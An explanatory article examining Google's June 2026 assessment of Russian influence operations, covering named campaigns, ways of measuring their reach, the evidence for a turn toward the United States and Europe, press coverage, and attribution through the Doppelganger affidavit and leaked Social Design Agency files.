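# Google's 2026 assessment of Russian influence operations: AI, fake news sites and a turn toward the United States and Europe

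## What are Russian influence operations, and how did they come to centre on Ukraine?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public's opinions or behaviour, usually while hiding who is behind it. Moscow ran such operations against the West during the Cold War. Today its operators work mostly online, using invented social media users, imitation news sites, forged documents and staged videos. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they focused mainly on the war. On 29 June 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that the operators were gradually returning to older targets, above all the United States, the European Union and NATO, and were using more generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request).

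Google's researchers call these campaigns information operations, or IO, while EU officials call them foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Most definitions involve concealment. Google describes "coordinated deceptive operations" that covertly influence what people read online. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* defines an influence operation as any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. An ambassador's speech would not qualify, because the audience knows who is speaking.

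Influence operations often spread lies, but they can also use opinions or true stories. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote commentary for African news sites. Many of the articles ran under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. One article from the same account argued that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize. No fact-checker could rule that opinion false, but the work was still an influence operation because its real author was hidden. A true story pushed by a hundred coordinated fake accounts would be one for the same reason.

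Google's removals do not rest on whether the material was true. Each entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the language of the material, whom it supported or attacked, and usually a country of origin. Google removed 310 YouTube channels that supported Ukraine in Ukrainian, and 45 channels linked to Denmark that favoured the EU and criticised Russia and the United States, because they were coordinated. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* similarly assesses an operation separately on how open it is about its origins, how good its content is and what it urges people to do.

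### State media, covert campaigns and volunteers

*The Bear Necessities*, Google's June 2026 assessment (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), uses the term "pro-Russia influence ecosystem" for a mix of overt, covert and independent activity that advances the Kremlin's aims, whether or not the Kremlin ordered it.

The overt part includes RT, the state television network that began in 2005 as Russia Today. Viewers can easily find out who pays for it, whether or not they like or trust it.

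A video that spread on X on 7 November 2024, two days after the US presidential election, illustrates a covert campaign. It shows men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed in a Trump T-shirt and a red hat. One post of the video drew 12.4 million views within about a day. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, believe it came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that their team at Clemson University had identified a year earlier. A new account had posted the video on a Russian-language Discord channel in late October. It then passed through a fake Telegram channel, a Ukrainian separatist politician's account and a Russian state media page before influencers with large followings shared it. Linvill and Warren call this process narrative laundering, in which each step puts more distance between the story and its source.

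It is harder to give a clear example of a volunteer, because a state can pose as one. Some hacktivists, or hackers who claim a political motive, are genuine sympathisers, and others are fronts for intelligence services. Sadowski and Wahlstrom are careful to call NoName057(16) a "self-proclaimed" hacktivist group. It appeared after the 2022 invasion and floods websites in Ukraine and allied countries with traffic until they fail. Its messages often cite Western support for Kyiv as the grievance.

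RT has also worked covertly. In September 2024 the US Justice Department charged two of its employees over Tenet, a media company in Tennessee that secretly paid pro-Trump influencers out of a budget of about $10 million. *Under the Radar* (Audinet and Gérard, 2024), which recounts the case, classifies actors by their relation to the state rather than by how openly they operate. Its categories are state bodies, private Russian entrepreneurs and contractors, and foreigners who help for money or from conviction. Under this scheme RT is a state body whether it acts openly or covertly.

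### From active measures to the war

"Active measures" was the Soviet name for covert work to influence politics abroad, including forgeries that agents planted in foreign newspapers. In the best-known case, Operation Infektion, the KGB spread the story in the 1980s that the US military had created the AIDS virus. Recorded Future (2021), a threat intelligence company, saw the same method in a modern campaign called Secondary Infektion, whose operators forged documents, placed them somewhere obscure and hoped that larger outlets would carry them. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) traced the forgeries across six years and 300 sites and platforms.

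Russia's online operations took on their familiar form in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in the Donbas. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Wagner mercenary group, set up the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company that ran fake social media accounts. The IRA became notorious for using them to stir up division among Americans around the 2016 presidential election, but Linvill and Warren point out that its original job was to spread disinformation about the new conflict in Ukraine. Ukraine is by far the most common target in the posts that social media platforms have publicly attributed to the agency.

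Ukraine and the United States were both targets from the start. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) lists a March 2014 petition for Alaska to secede and rejoin Russia, which Kremlin actors created and promoted. According to Google, the operators' general aims before the full-scale invasion were to exploit divisions within and between adversary countries, weaken confidence in democratic institutions and sow distrust inside NATO and the EU. In 2022, the operators began to devote a larger share of their effort to the war.

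The change began on 1 March 2022, when the EU adopted a regulation suspending the distribution of RT and its sister outlet Sputnik in all member states. Broadcasters dropped the channels, search engines delisted the websites and internet providers blocked them. Audinet and Gérard report that monthly visits to Sputnik's French site fell from 12 million just before the invasion to 350,000 a year later. Both organisations responded by hiding their activity. Within days of the ban, RT's German service had begun registering copies of its site under other addresses, and it ended up with about a dozen. Audinet and Gérard call this process "clandestinization", and it has made state media harder to distinguish from covert campaigns since 2022.

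Existing covert campaigns turned to the war in Ukraine. Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*, which summarises research by the security firm Mandiant, reports that Secondary Infektion aimed fake stories about the war at Ukrainian audiences in the months around the invasion. Ghostwriter, a long-running campaign whose operator works from Belarus, tried to turn Ukraine and Poland against each other. Among Google's removals for April to June 2022, Huntley (2022), in *TAG Bulletin*, lists seven campaigns with links to Russia, all of which dealt with Ukraine in some way. They included IRA-linked channels defending the seizure of Crimea in Russian, French, Arabic and Chinese. Another, which Google linked to both Russia and Azerbaijan, was apparently run just to make money from sensational war videos.

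New campaigns followed, and some outlasted older ones such as Secondary Infektion, which is now dormant. Sadowski and Wahlstrom treat Operation Overload, a campaign of fake videos under the logos of real media, as one of Secondary Infektion's successors. They say it emerged to support the war effort and later served other Russian aims as well.

A campaign can "centre on Ukraine" in two senses. Ukrainians may be the audience, as they were for Secondary Infektion's stories in 2022, or Ukraine may be the subject of material written for another audience. The mannequin video was about Ukraine but aimed at Americans, since its purpose was to make Trump voters want to cut off aid. It could be counted as an operation "against the United States" or as one "about Ukraine".

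### The main campaigns and their names

Six campaigns appear repeatedly in Western research. The dates below are when researchers first noticed or traced the activity, which may have started earlier.

| Campaign | Other names | First seen | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary Infektion | none in common use | 2014 | Forged documents on many platforms |
| Doppelganger | RRN | 2022 | Copies of real news websites |
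| Operation Overload | Matryoshka, Storm-1679 | 2023 | Fake videos bearing media logos |
| Pravda network | Portal Kombat | 2023 | Mass republishing of Kremlin material |
| Storm-1516 | none in common use | late 2023 | Staged scandals on invented sites |
| CopyCop | some researchers count it as part of Storm-1516 | 2024 | AI-written articles on fake sites |

The operators do not announce what they call themselves, so whoever finds a campaign names it. Microsoft assigned the "Storm" numbers, and the French authorities chose the name Portal Kombat. Until July 2026, even Google had two sets of names, one from Mandiant, which it had bought, and one from its own Threat Analysis Group. Mandiant called a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence APT44, while the Threat Analysis Group called it FROZENBARENTS. Google now calls it SANDWORM RELIC.

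Better naming solves only part of the problem. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), no two organisations see exactly the same activity, so their names rarely match one to one. One team may find a set of websites while another finds the videos on those sites. It can take years to settle whether they have found one campaign or two, and the question is still open for CopyCop and Storm-1516.

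### How far an operation spreads

Researchers who find an operation usually want to know whether it matters, and they can seldom tell what the operators hoped to achieve. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, proposed ranking operations by something that outsiders can observe, namely where the material turns up. The scale has six categories:

- Category One: the material stays in one community on one platform.
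- Category Two: it stays in one community but appears on several platforms, or it reaches several communities on a single platform.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: it leaves social media and mainstream news outlets carry it.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

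An operation can rank higher with a smaller audience, as two Russian cases from OpenAI's report show. Rybar, a pro-war network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT to write posts and comments. OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat them and placed the operation at the top of Category Three. The operation behind "Dr Godsin" had a Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and others with almost none, but real African news sites published its articles, which put it at the low end of Category Four. Linvill and Warren report that JD Vance publicly repeated at least one of Storm-1516's stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy and his wife, which would meet the test for Category Five.

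The scale measures how widely a story spreads, not whether people believe it. It also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a firm used AI to run fake personas for political clients. The personas were meant to build relationships inside online communities rather than to make posts go viral, so an operation like this could achieve its aims and still rank at the bottom of the scale.

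### What Google can see

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which wrote the June 2026 assessment, tracks state-backed hacking, cybercrime and influence operations. Google formed it by combining the Threat Analysis Group, which defended Google's products and users, with the intelligence arm of Mandiant, whose investigators work inside the networks of hacked organisations.

Few organisations outside governments can see as much of these operations as Google. When influence operators upload videos to YouTube, buy advertisements, open a blog on Google's Blogger service or try to get a site into Google News, they leave traces that Google can act on. In April 2026 it closed 505 YouTube channels that it linked to a single Russian consulting firm. Google also owns the Gemini family of AI models. A company that runs a model can see what operators ask it to produce before anything appears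 in public. OpenAI's investigators, who have similar access to ChatGPT prompts, matched six posts by six different X accounts to one prompt.

Much of the traffic runs through platforms that Google does not own. The mannequin video, for example, went from Discord to Telegram to X. Google depends partly on others for such cases, and its bulletin credits Meta and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab with leads. The user behind "Dr Godsin" worked with ChatGPT but also asked it for image prompts to use in Gemini, so neither OpenAI nor Google would have seen the whole operation.

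Outsiders can check little of this. The bulletin does not name the 505 channels or the consulting firm. When Google attributes an operation to Russia based on account data that only its staff can read, other researchers have to find independent evidence or trust the company. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells threat intelligence.

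## What did Google report in June 2026, and what evidence did it give?

Sadowski and Wahlstrom published *The Bear Necessities* as a long post on Google Cloud's blog. Most of it describes the pro-Russia influence ecosystem's aims, targets and methods, and the ties between the people involved. Only a few paragraphs deal with the claim that made the news, which is that the operators are turning back toward the United States and Europe.

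### How strong is the central claim?

The two analysts write that activity which had adapted to the war in Ukraine is "gradually pivoting back" to Russia's established objectives. They say this "likely signals" more attention to targets outside Ukraine, and that operations against the EU, NATO and other top targets "may intensify". Their wording is more tentative about what Google expects than about what it has seen. They don't attach a probability or level of confidence to "likely", though intelligence agencies often do.

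Google expects Russian operations about the war to continue, and Ukraine to stay a priority even after a peace agreement. One passage describes Moscow's pre-war aims as a "concurrent focus", which suggests that the Western work comes on top of the Ukrainian work. But the same passage opens with the blunter statement that operations "are pivoting" from a "near singular focus" on Ukraine, which, read alone, would make the turn seem sharper and further along.

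Google connects the turn toward the United States and Europe to Russia's wish to emerge from international isolation. It doesn't develop this explanation, even though covert campaigns against Western governments could just as easily prolong the isolation.

### Objectives and targets

Sadowski and Wahlstrom infer five Russian objectives from the activity they have observed and group them by distance from Moscow. Furthest away, the Kremlin wants to weaken the West's leading position and improve Russia's own. In the countries around Russia, it wants to keep Moscow's dominance where it survives and restore it where it has been lost. At home, it wants the regime to stay stable.

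The main targets of Russian influence operations are Russia's perceived adversaries, first the United States and then NATO and the EU. Next come the former Soviet states, which Moscow regards as its sphere of influence, and the Middle East and Africa, where covert campaigns appear occasionally, probably to support other Russian projects. The operations also target Russians themselves.

Russia's state media produce material for six continents, while its covert operations mostly target the West and Russia's neighbours. The analysts think this suggests limited resources. If they are right, more work on the West should eventually mean less work on something else, but they don't say which work has decreased.

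Google also lists events that attract the operators. Elections are the most familiar. The Olympics matter because Russia treats taking part as a question of national prestige and has faced bans. The list also includes the war in Ukraine and sudden crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. These regions and events are so broad that nearly any Russian operation would fit one of them. The list is a useful guide to where campaigns may appear, but it can't show that they have moved from one region to another.

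### Five tactics, and very little about AI

The post describes five tactics, which the analysts call a sample. One is to exploit existing divisions in a society, which they call "narrative resonance". Another is to copy real news brands or invent new ones. Operators also contact people directly by email, text or messaging app, where outsiders have more trouble seeing the messages. Others combine influence work with hacking. They may wipe a victim's computers while posting a false surrender message on its website, or steal documents and publish them through an invented persona, sometimes after altering them. Sometimes they intend the intrusion itself to frighten the victim.

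These four tactics predate the current AI boom. The fifth is generative AI, which the analysts say pro-Russia operators increasingly use for planning, research and content creation. They give no example of an AI-made article or video, and no figure for how much use has grown. For more, they refer readers to Google's latest AI threat tracker. The edition published seven weeks earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that operators' attempts to use AI for content and coding had produced no breakthrough capability for influence campaigns. The June post doesn't mention that finding.

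### How the parts work together

The longest part of the post sets out ten "dynamics", or regular features of the ecosystem. Several concern how hard the ecosystem is to shut down. New campaigns appear as old ones go quiet, and exposure often changes little. Doppelganger, the campaign that copies news websites, keeps moving to new web addresses. Other operators keep using accounts that researchers have exposed, and some make fun of the exposure, as a persona from an older campaign aimed at Americans did. Established accounts also promote new ones, so a new channel can draw on an existing audience.

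Other dynamics involve overlap between roles that look separate. Spies publish what they steal, hacktivists spread political messages, state media work with covert operators, and contractors build tools and run campaigns for government clients. In 2022, for example, the hacking group COLDRIVER tried to deepen divisions in British politics by leaking material it had stolen from espionage targets. A separate entry covers campaigns inside Russia. Before the March 2024 presidential election, one group registered websites and tried to mislead opposition voters about the time of a protest against Vladimir Putin.

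The remaining dynamics concern who directs the operations. Moscow can turn the whole ecosystem to one subject, as it did with the invasion of Ukraine, while smaller groups of operators deal with local events. The analysts warn that similar messages don't prove coordination, because unconnected operators often react to the same news in similar ways, and coordination is less common.

That warning matters for the central claim because, if many operators follow the news, their output will move away from Ukraine whenever another story dominates, whether or not anyone in the Kremlin has decided on a new direction. The analysts still conclude that Russia "reorients its influence ecosystem", which sounds like a decision, but they offer no evidence that would show whether the change was deliberate or came from operators following the news.

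### Did the war make the operators better?

Sadowski and Wahlstrom call the war a "feedback loop" that let Russia refine its methods, and they expect the operators to apply the lessons elsewhere. They don't explain how the loop works. One possible explanation is that a war produces new events every day, so an operator can put out a false story about a battle, see which version spreads and which accounts the platforms remove, and try something different the next morning. It is harder to learn from a campaign to erode trust in NATO, which can run for years without anyone knowing whether it had an effect.

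This is plausible, but the post contains no case in which operators dropped a method because it had failed or repeated one because it had worked. The closest examples are Doppelganger and the state media outlets, which changed their web addresses after blocks and sanctions. Those operators learned how to stay online, which is a different skill from persuading people. The war also brought a rush of new campaigns and hacktivist groups, but that growth does not necessarily mean the operators became more skilled.

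The analysts similarly infer that the Kremlin likely considers these methods cheap and successful, because they see tactics multiplying and new actors taking up influence work. The Kremlin may well think so, but governments also keep paying for programmes whose results nobody has measured, and contractors have every reason to report success. Even if the Kremlin does believe the campaigns work, it could be wrong.

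### What evidence is there for the shift?

Google published no dataset with the post. The post doesn't count operations by target and year or define what would qualify as a shift. It describes about a dozen cases, most of which illustrate how the ecosystem works and provide little evidence of where it is heading. Several date from 2022 or 2024, too early to show a recent turn. One of the newest, from February 2026, still targeted Ukraine. In that case, the self-proclaimed hacktivist group PalachPro claimed to have broken into a Ukrainian government portal. The attacks by NoName057(16) on the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy fit the claimed shift better, although that group usually cites Western support for Kyiv as its grievance.

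The post also mentions that the Pravda network (Portal Kombat) promoted material about Russian drones over Poland. Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian networks exploit drone incursions to undermine EU support for Ukraine* summarises Google's earlier study of the same episode. After at least three Russian drones violated Polish airspace in September 2025, three Russia-linked operations used the incident to undermine trust in European governments and weaken support for Ukraine. Like the mannequin video, this case could fit either the old focus or the new one, because the material was aimed at Europeans but was still about the war.

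Google's account of the starting point is unclear in the same way. *Fog of War*, an earlier Google report on the conflict, listed three wartime goals of Russian information operations: to undermine the Ukrainian government, to fracture international support for Ukraine and to maintain support for the war inside Russia. The second goal requires foreign audiences, so Western publics were already a target during the years of "near singular focus". The phrase therefore only makes sense if it refers to the material's subject rather than its audience. To show a change, Google would need evidence that less of the material aimed at Germans or Americans now deals with the war, but the June post provides none.

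Google had also predicted the turn. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* said that Russia's cyber operations would look past short-term support for the war to long-term global goals, and that pro-Russian influence operations were likely to intensify against the United States and other Western nations. The forecast was out by 5 November 2025, when Ramel (2025) reported on it in *Google Cloud Predicts AI Driven Cyber Threat Surge in 2026*. It gave some support for its view of influence operations, citing activity around the 2025 elections in Poland, Germany, Canada and Moldova. Less than eight months later, Google reported the turn as an observation. The forecast may have been right, but without a measure that could have shown it to be wrong, it is hard to know how severely anyone tested it.

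Google's bulletin for April to June 2026 contains 28 entries linked to Russia, and only 12 of them mention Ukraine. Fifteen list the United States, the EU, NATO or "the West" among the targets of criticism. That fits Sadowski and Wahlstrom's account of a wider focus, though figures for one quarter can't show a change. Sixteen entries describe criticism of Armenia or Moldova, so the operators seem to focus on Russia's neighbours at least as much as on the West.

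A count of channels gives a different picture.

| Russia-linked removals, April to June 2026 | Total | Mention Ukraine as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the bulletin | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| YouTube channels | 2,083 | 1,370 (66%) |

More than half of the channels, 1,192, belonged to one Russian consulting firm's network, which criticised Ukraine, NATO and the West. About nine in ten channels published only in Russian, which few Americans or Western Europeans understand. The total had hardly changed in a year. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Hamilton 2.0 Analysis* reports that Google removed more than 2,000 Russia-linked channels in the same quarter of 2025.

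These numbers are inconclusive because some campaigns appear in several entries, one operator can open hundreds of throwaway channels, and Google can only remove what it finds. They do show that the answer depends on what one counts, so it's a pity that the June post gives no counts. Kohanets reports in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* that the EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign manipulation in 2025, with Ukraine still the primary target.

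Google's analysts may have better evidence than they published, given what the company can see through Gemini and Mandiant. Google also has a commercial interest in warning about a growing threat, and a banner at the top of the post advertises Google Threat Intelligence and invites readers to "Get a Demo". This doesn't make the warning false, and the bulletin gives it some support. Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy made a similar complaint about missing detail in 2025. He welcomed Google's removals, noting that some of its peers had stopped making them, but criticised how little the company disclosed about them. For now, the shift is best treated as the judgement of well-placed specialists who have not shown how they reached it.

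### What did the press make of it?

The Register, a technology news site, covered the post on the day it appeared, and shorter pieces followed. The fullest of these, Mitchell's (2026) *Google says Russia shifts influence focus beyond Ukraine*, notes that Ukraine remains a priority. But Mitchell calls the growing use of generative AI "a key finding", which gives a lot of weight to a short passage in Google's post. Mitchell also mistakenly lists "shaping outcomes around military and political objectives" as one of Russia's five aims, when Google's text describes all five as serving military or political objectives.

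SC Media, a cybersecurity outlet, published a three-paragraph brief on 30 June that credited The Register. The headline of SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) omits "gradually" and "likely", which is normal for a headline. It also changes "pro-Russia" to "Russian", although Google's term includes sympathisers who may take no orders from Moscow. The brief also reverses the history. It describes the operations as "initially focused on Ukraine" and now expanding to the United States and Europe, but Google's main point was that the operators are returning to targets they had before the war. The web address of The Register's story includes the word "back", so SC Media's staff seem to have lost the idea when they condensed the story.

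SC Media ends its brief by saying that Russian cyber groups now make extensive use of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and create lures. That claim has no basis in Google's post. Sadowski and Wahlstrom mention neither product and don't discuss AI-written malware. SC Magazine UK removed AI from the headline of its version, *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe*, but kept the sentence.

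The AI detail probably came from other research published around that time. WithSecure's *GREYVIBE* describes a Russia-linked hacking group that used ChatGPT, Gemini and image generators at every stage of its operations, including for lures and malware. In May, The Record had also reported Ukrainian findings that Russian hackers were increasingly using ChatGPT and Gemini to write and debug malicious code. Both reports are about hacking rather than swaying public opinion. Hassan Nejad writes in *GREYVIBE* that the group had been attacking Ukraine and organisations connected with it since at least August 2025. If the detail did come from this research, it describes attacks on Ukraine, even though the story is about Russia's turn away from Ukraine.

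## Who runs the campaigns, and how is that established?

The term "pro-Russia" lets Google describe whom an operation helps without claiming that Moscow ordered it. Some participants are state employees, some work for pay and some just agree with Moscow.

It can be hard for viewers to tell who was paid to spread a story and who believed it. In June 2025 a fake news video claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal Russian report on how the story spread. According to the report, 19 "project contractors" shared the claim abroad. The report also mentions foreign bloggers with large followings who passed on the video, but RFE/RL's account doesn't make clear whether any of them were contractors.

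Some participants may not know whom they are working for. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a plan to desecrate a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle in September 2024 in the name of "Ukrainian nationalists". The planners thought the police would probably arrest the culprits, so they required recruits who believed that a charity founded by Ukraine's first lady had hired them. A truthful confession would then have misled the police. The attack apparently never happened.

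Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators usually have to show that a set of sites or accounts belongs together, then find the people who run it, then find out who instructs or pays those people. They often complete the first two steps but not the third.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
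|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as server addresses and browser cookies | The same people or devices ran several sites or accounts | Operators rent foreign servers and invent identities; traces rarely reveal who gave the orders |
| Language and working hours | The operators' likely mother tongue and time zone | Millions of people share both, and a careful operator can fake them |
| Money | Who bought a web address or paid a contractor | Middlemen and cryptocurrency can break the trail |
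| Leaked files | Plans, job titles, instructions and approvals | Someone may have forged or selected them, and contractors exaggerate |
| Intelligence released by governments | Conclusions from sources that outsiders can't reach | Governments often withhold the evidence, and have their own interests |

Language is weak evidence of who runs a campaign. Many people outside Russia speak Russian as their first language, and a campaign that pays translators may publish text with no Russian turns of phrase. Similar messages are even weaker evidence, as Google's analysts warn.

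### From Doppelganger to the Presidential Administration

The best-documented case is Doppelganger, the campaign of copied news websites. Governments named those they held responsible before publishing much of their evidence. The EU sanctioned several Russian companies and individuals over the campaign in July 2023. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) announced sanctions on 20 March 2024 against two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, and against SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and Structura's chief executive, Nikolai Tupikin. American officials said the four had worked "at the direction of" the Russian Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. The announcement described the fake sites but gave no evidence that the Administration had directed the work.

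Much more became public in September 2024, when an FBI agent asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for permission to seize 32 web addresses. The request, the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), shows the reasoning step by step.

The agent started with four online personas, apparently invented, that had rented dozens of addresses imitating news organisations. All four had imitated *Der Spiegel*, and three had also imitated *Bild* and T-Online. They also paid and set up email accounts in similar ways. These similarities are good evidence of one operation rather than four, but they don't identify the operators.

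Finding out where they worked was harder. The personas connected through rented servers, in one case at least three layers deep, so the visible internet addresses were of little use. The time stamps were more helpful, because the vast majority of logins fell roughly within Moscow business hours. That is consistent with Russia, but also with Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi, which keep the same time. One persona's purchases also extended well beyond business hours, from 4:22 a.m. to 6:08 p.m. The agent argues that elaborate concealment is common in state-sanctioned work, but this is a weaker point, since the agent notes elsewhere that ordinary cybercriminals also hide behind rented servers.

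Investigators also traced the money to Russia, but the evidence did not show that SDA had paid it. They followed the personas' cryptocurrency payments to a group of digital wallets, and from there to an account at a currency exchange. The account's owner, whom the agent calls "Konstantin", had registered with Russian identity documents and had only ever logged in from Russian internet addresses. When US officers interviewed him in March 2024, he said he was a middleman who moved funds for people he never dealt with directly, and that he didn't know where the money came from. The link to Russia still helped the prosecutors, whose money-laundering argument required the funds to have come from abroad.

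Most of the evidence linking the sites to SDA comes from the company's own records, which the FBI had obtained by June 2024. They include at least 27 invoices for translations, each listing the files the translator had worked on. One invoice, from 18 December 2023, listed six files whose names matched articles on fake *Washington Post* and Fox News sites. For example, a file called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles" matched an article with the same headline plus the words "like a House of Cards". It is hard to explain why a public relations company would have this invoice unless it was involved with the fake sites.

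Investigators also found a cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's device, linking an SDA employee's email account to the address of Journalisten Freikorps, one of the campaign's invented German news brands. The link means someone had opened both accounts on the same device. In another internal document, SDA staff listed 15 publications about Doppelganger by journalists, companies and officials, and described them as attempts to counter "our narratives". The list is persuasive together with the invoices and the cookie, though on its own it could be a contractor taking credit for someone else's work.

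The evidence for the last link, from SDA to the Presidential Administration, is largely Gambashidze's notes of at least 20 meetings with officials between April 2022 and April 2023. Eight of the notes mention "SVK", whom the agent takes to be Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. At least 13 list "SAZ", whom the agent identifies as Sofia Zakharova, another official there. On 16 April 2022, Gambashidze wrote down SVK's reactions to propaganda ideas, such as "well received" and "need to work". The notes from 13 July record a decision to concentrate on Germany and mention changing "Russian Reliable News" to "Recent". Recent Reliable News became one of Doppelganger's best-known brands, so this detail links the meeting to the public campaign.

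According to notes from January 2023, the participants had "reported to the President about the project", which the agent takes to mean Putin. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco claimed in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* that the companies had acted "at Putin's direction". The notes support Kiriyenko's involvement much better than they support that claim, because a report to Putin about the project would not show that he ordered it.

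The affidavit also presents only one side's case. The agent had to show probable cause, which is enough for a seizure but far less than a conviction requires. The identifications of officials rest partly on initials and context. Gambashidze's partial denial appears only in a footnote, at second hand. A relative who is a US citizen told the FBI that Gambashidze knew about the sanctions and had claimed that "what they say about me is not completely true".

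### Why use contractors?

SDA specialises in election campaigns, and its website listed the Russian parliament and interior ministry among its clients. Having government clients doesn't prove that a company does everything on government orders, which is why the meeting notes matter. Structura, in the building next door, offered website design and experience with bots. A third organisation, ANO Dialog, ran invented news brands instead of copies of real ones, according to the US Department of Justice. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a report from Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute based on leaked company files, treats SDA as one of several actors behind Doppelganger.

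Sadowski and Wahlstrom think outsourcing gives the Russian government extra staff and a way to deny responsibility. The practice extends to hacking. The Russian IT contractor NTC Vulkan supplied tools to the unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that sponsors the hacking group APT44. But contractors leave behind invoices, staff lists and progress reports, and SDA has lost control of its files at least twice.

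### The 2024 leak

Less than two weeks after the FBI's affidavit became public, European journalists began reporting on thousands of files from SDA's servers. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers" listing 73 pieces of disinformation. In minutes from September 2023, Zakharova boasts that "our new team" invented a story about child abductions and that Americans published it. If the minutes are accurate, an official in the Presidential Administration knew that the stories she was buying from SDA were false and was pleased with them.

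European intelligence sources considered the files authentic, according to Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU*. The journalists also had several of the documents that the FBI had cited. This overlap supports the files' authenticity but may not independently confirm it, because both sets of copies could have come from the same break-in. Neither Gambashidze nor the Presidential Administration answered Laine and Morozova's questions.

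The next leak contains further evidence for the 2024 material. In a chat from December 2024, Zakharova lists questions for "Ilya", including why he had taken notes at all the closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence agency. She also asks "Nikolai", presumably Tupikin, how the company's network had been penetrated so easily. gnidaproject reproduces the full list in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*. If the chat is genuine, the official who attended the meetings treated the notes as real and was furious that they existed.

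### The 2026 leak: one set of files or several?

The newer files, which Laine and colleagues reported on in May 2026, include reports, proposals and screenshots from a workplace chat system that SDA staff shared with officials. Users have pseudonyms such as "Immanuel Kant" and "Peter Parker". The screenshots show the chat as seen from the account of "Kristin Kiler", which a spreadsheet in the leak lists as Zakharova's. She discusses funding, and in one message she is waiting for "the go-ahead from SVK".

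Several news organisations then published similar revelations, but not all of them had found their own evidence. RFE/RL certainly had the same files. RFE/RL, Laine and colleagues, and Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* all report that Delfi Estonia, an Estonian news outlet, obtained the files.

Bloomberg's reporters don't say who gave them the documents. But Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe the same "Kristin Kiler" alias, the same message about SVK and the same assessment of the Dubai story, with its 19 contractors. They had 73 files, which fits the "several dozen" that Laine and colleagues mention.

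The German news portal t-online almost certainly drew on this material as well. A summary of its report, osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, mentions a planned German reference site with over 200,000 pages. The same number appears in *Projects 2026*, a translation of a file from the Delfi leak. Both the summary and Laine and colleagues also describe a chat about vandals who put expanding foam into car exhausts and left stickers to incriminate the Greens.

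The accounts differ in places. RFE/RL's journalists used metadata to date the internal report on the Dubai story to 9 June 2025, while Baker and Bengani date the assessment to September. Someone may have created the file in June and updated it later, but neither outlet explains the difference. The outlets may also have had slightly different selections of files. But their reports overlap in far too much detail for coincidence, and should count as coverage of one leak that several newsrooms examined.

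Most of the documents carry no SDA logo, and many have no clear author, so it matters which newsrooms checked them. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that the files looked genuine, partly because they resembled SDA documents released in 2024, though a competent forger could have copied those. In a stronger test, Bloomberg's reporters used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian internet address that also appears in the files.

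The political scientist Thomas Rid told t-online that he assumed the leak was genuine, while Germany's domestic intelligence service was still assessing it, according to osna.fm. SDA, the Presidential Administration and the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov did not respond to journalists' questions about the files.

### What do the files show about the Dubai apartment?

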